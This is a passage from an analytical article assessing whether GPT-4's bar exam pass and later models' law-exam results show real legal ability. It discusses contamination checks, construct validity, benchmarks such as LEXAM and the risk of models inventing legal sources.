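In both versions, the authors argue for using such models because legal help is expensive and demand for it goes unmet. They say society needs a "force multiplier", a technology that makes the existing supply of legal help go further. They warn that GPT-4 may invent sources, misinterpret facts or fail to follow ethical requirements, and they advise keeping a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future". They still end by saying that the force multiplier "is finally here". An exam score can't establish that, because it doesn't measure what a service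 costs or whether clients are better off.

Illinois Tech's press release went further than either version. It said the paper proved that AI can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". It mentioned invented answers only to say that GPT-4 gave fewer of them, and it left out the paper's call for human oversight. Katz's quoted remarks were more careful. He called the exam an interesting test because it "highlights the prospect" of wider access to legal services.

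### The authors' best evidence

The performance test (MPT), which Katz and colleagues call a "lawyering exercise", is the part of the exam that most resembles a lawyer's work. A model that only repeated law from its training data would do badly on it, because the test is set in an invented jurisdiction.

GPT-4's memo on a marriage annulment suggests that it could do more than that. One issue was whether the law of Columbia or Franklin, two fictional states, applied. GPT-4 concluded that Columbia's law probably applied and gave reasonable arguments based on which state had the more significant relationship to the marriage. ChatGPT's answer was about as long and looked plausible, but it reached the wrong conclusion and cited the wrong section of a standard legal reference work for the test it applied.

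The MPT leaves out much of a lawyer's job. Each task was about 5,200 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words, and included all the law the candidate needed. Candidates did not have to search for cases, question a client or decide which problem to work on. Katz and his colleagues also simplified the tasks by splitting them up.

They also argue that better techniques would almost certainly improve GPT-4's results, since they tested it with minimal prompting. Such techniques include having the model reason step by step and letting it look up documents before it answers. Scores did have room to rise, as Martínez soon confirmed on the multiple-choice part by using worked examples. But a higher score on the same exam would not show whether the exam measures legal ability well.

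### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

A model can score well on questions in its training data by recalling the answers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this concern about OpenAI's exam results in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, on the site AI as Normal Technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence came from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. They then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September, which fits the September 2021 cutoff of its training data. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

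OpenAI checked the bar exam and its other test exams for contamination in four steps:

1. It removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text.
2. It picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question.
3. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three strings appeared in the training text.
4. It discarded the contaminated questions and recalculated the score.

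OpenAI found no matches in GPT-4's training data for the UBE, but it found matches for 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. GPT-4 answered 64% of the matched LSAT questions correctly and 84% of the others, so excluding the matched questions raised its score from 163 to 169. Exact copies in the training data therefore don't seem to have helped it much on the LSAT, although the matched questions may also have been harder.

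The check could easily miss a near copy, such as a bar question posted online with different names and numbers. The copy would escape detection if each of the three strings contained a change. OpenAI did not check the human feedback data used in the final stage of training, reasoning that this much smaller set was unlikely to contain any particular question. Its results table gives the number of UBE questions as 400, which is actually the number of points, so the table does not show how many questions OpenAI checked. According to the published version of the paper, the check covered every question. "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" concludes that the questions "are not within the provenance" of the model, which is a firmer claim than such a check can justify.

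Outsiders cannot repeat the check, because OpenAI released neither GPT-4's training data nor an account of how it assembled them.

The dates of the questions provide some independent evidence about whether GPT-4 had seen them. It is unlikely to have seen the essays and performance tests, which come from July 2022, ten months after the training cutoff. It is more likely to have seen the multiple-choice questions, because NCBE released the practice exam in 2021 and drew it from earlier bar exams. All the questions came from past exams, but Narayanan and Kapoor inferred that OpenAI's collaborators had conducted a "fresh exam", and only for that reason thought the bar exam was probably free of contamination. The MBE score is therefore the part of the result with the best supported marking, but also the part most exposed to contamination.

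However, memorization would have to be extensive to overturn the pass. With 140 points from the written part, GPT-4 needed 130 on the MBE to reach 270, the most common pass mark. Extrapolation from the raw-to-scaled score conversions given earlier suggests that 130 requires about 58% correct answers, compared with GPT-4's 75.7%. GPT-4 would have fallen short only if about 35 of its 151 correct answers depended on having seen the question before.

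### From exam answers to legal work

Narayanan and Kapoor considered contamination the smaller problem. Their main objection was that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a language model. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. People need a certain depth of reasoning to pass, which they later use at work. A model has seen so many similar questions that it may pass with shallower reasoning, which could fail on something new, such as a recent court decision.

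They also argued that the bar exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills. This criticism applies to the MBE and the essays but much less to the MPT.

One of the objections Martínez added is that the UBE tests general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, so a good score does not show that a model knows the rules that apply to a real client. The same is true of human candidates, but they can research a state's law once they start work, whereas GPT-4, as Katz and colleagues tested it, could not look anything up.

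Martínez also wrote that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam "open-book", because it was trained on so much text. The analogy is imperfect because a student with an open book can check a rule before relying on it, whereas GPT-4 had to answer from what it had retained, and it got a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong. If the advantage is real, it makes the comparison with examinees unfair, but it matters less for legal practice, where lawyers can consult any source. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested comparing models with professionals who have internet access, but thought it would be even better to study professionals using AI in their own work.

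He also pointed out that candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass, so a high score is weaker evidence of a lawyer's ability than a high LSAT score is of a law school applicant's. In his view, the essays come closest to what lawyers do. Relative to human examinees, GPT-4 did worse on that half of the exam than on the other.

These arguments show that the exam can't establish whether GPT-4 was good or bad at legal work, and that other kinds of test are needed to find out.

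### Later models on law exams

Professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave their final exams to three OpenAI models and marked the answers on the same curve as their students' answers. The marking of GPT-4's bar exam essays had lacked this human comparison. According to the abstract quoted in The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025), GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, would have received grades between B+ and D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, the professors tested o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It earned three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B.

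The lowest of o3's grades, in administrative law, illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point about new decisions. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a leading case on when courts should defer to government agencies, after o3's training data ended, so the model relied on law that no longer applied. A lawyer who made the same mistake could lose a case, but a model that can search for current law could avoid the mistake.

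In spring 2026, the professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. It earned two A+s, a B+ and five other grades in the A range, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors saw no clear improvement over o3 and described an "apparent plateau", but acknowledged that the small sample might be misleading. The grading scale could also hide improvement, because A+ is the highest grade. The improvement from GPT-4-turbo to o3 is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

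*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss benchmark, covers far more questions, drawn from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. On the questions that require a written answer, GPT-5 averaged 70.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, averaged 56.9. Three AI models marked each answer, and the lowest mark counted. To test this method, three legal experts marked a sample of 50 answers. Whichever expert was compared with the AI panel, the panel's marks were closer to the other two experts' marks than that expert's were on at least 34 of the 50 answers.

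The multiple-choice results are directly relevant to the MBE. Fan and colleagues gave models the same questions with 4, 8, 16 or 32 options. Each question contained five statements, and each option was a different combination of them.

| | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
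| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

A model that could identify which statements were true would do equally well with any number of options. The steep decline suggests that part of the accuracy on four options comes from eliminating wrong answers, or from luck. The MBE also has four options per question, but human examinees benefit from elimination too, so this does not undermine GPT-4's comparison with them. Clients' problems, however, don't come with a list of answers to choose from.

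Models also did better on international and general legal questions than on questions about Swiss law. This fits Martínez's warning that general legal knowledge may not carry over to a particular jurisdiction. Language may explain some of the gap, since the models did worse on German exams than on English ones. The Zurich exams were on a public website, so they too may have been in the models' training data.

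A mock bar exam in Thailand in early 2026 had stronger safeguards. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three new essay questions to eight AI models and 42 law students. Trained bar examiners wrote the questions and marked all the answers without knowing that any came from AI. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30, within the range of the students' scores but below the conventional pass mark of 15.

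That average is less impressive than the Maryland grades, but the two results are hard to compare because the Thai group included open-weight models as well as leading commercial ones, and all three questions concerned a single legal code. The study does show that a fully blind test with unseen questions is feasible.

Marks for legal essays can also vary widely between examiners. On one question, some answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2, and the official rules did not settle who was right. The researchers then had 26 AI models mark the same answers. Most sided with the two more generous examiners, and none consistently matched the stricter one. So even when models agree, they may not have considered every reasonable reading of a rule, which a lawyer may need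 to do to anticipate an opponent's argument.

### Tests closer to legal work

In an experiment led by Julian Nyarko, 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons between AI answers and their colleagues' answers to students' questions about contract law. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the professors preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of answers by professors. Explaining the law clearly is part of a lawyer's job, but the experiment did not test advice to clients with disputed facts and money at stake.

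In April 2026, Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* quoted Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, as reporting that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on Harvey's legal benchmark, with perfect scores on 43% of tasks. Harvey has an interest in reporting a high figure, but even by its account the model fell short of a perfect score on 57% of tasks. A lawyer would still have to review the model's work to find out what was missing or wrong.

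Models still invent sources. Fan and colleagues found flawed reasoning and references to incorrect or fictitious authorities in models' answers to the Zurich exams. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite research by Magesh and others that documented hallucinations, or confident false statements, in legal research tools already on the market. Best Law Firms' *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* contrasts o3's grades at Maryland with the errors, ethical lapses and sanctions that law firms, including large and elite ones, have faced when using AI. These cases show that errors get past the human review that Katz and colleagues recommended. They don't show how often AI makes mistakes, because that would require knowing how often lawyers use it without incident.

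That review depends on lawyers who can recognize a bad draft, a skill the UBE did not test directly. Its essays and performance tests required candidates to write their own answers. The legal education organisation AccessLex (2026) argues that to pass the NextGen exam and use AI appropriately, students must also learn to evaluate existing text, explain why it may not fit the law or the client's needs, and suggest improvements.
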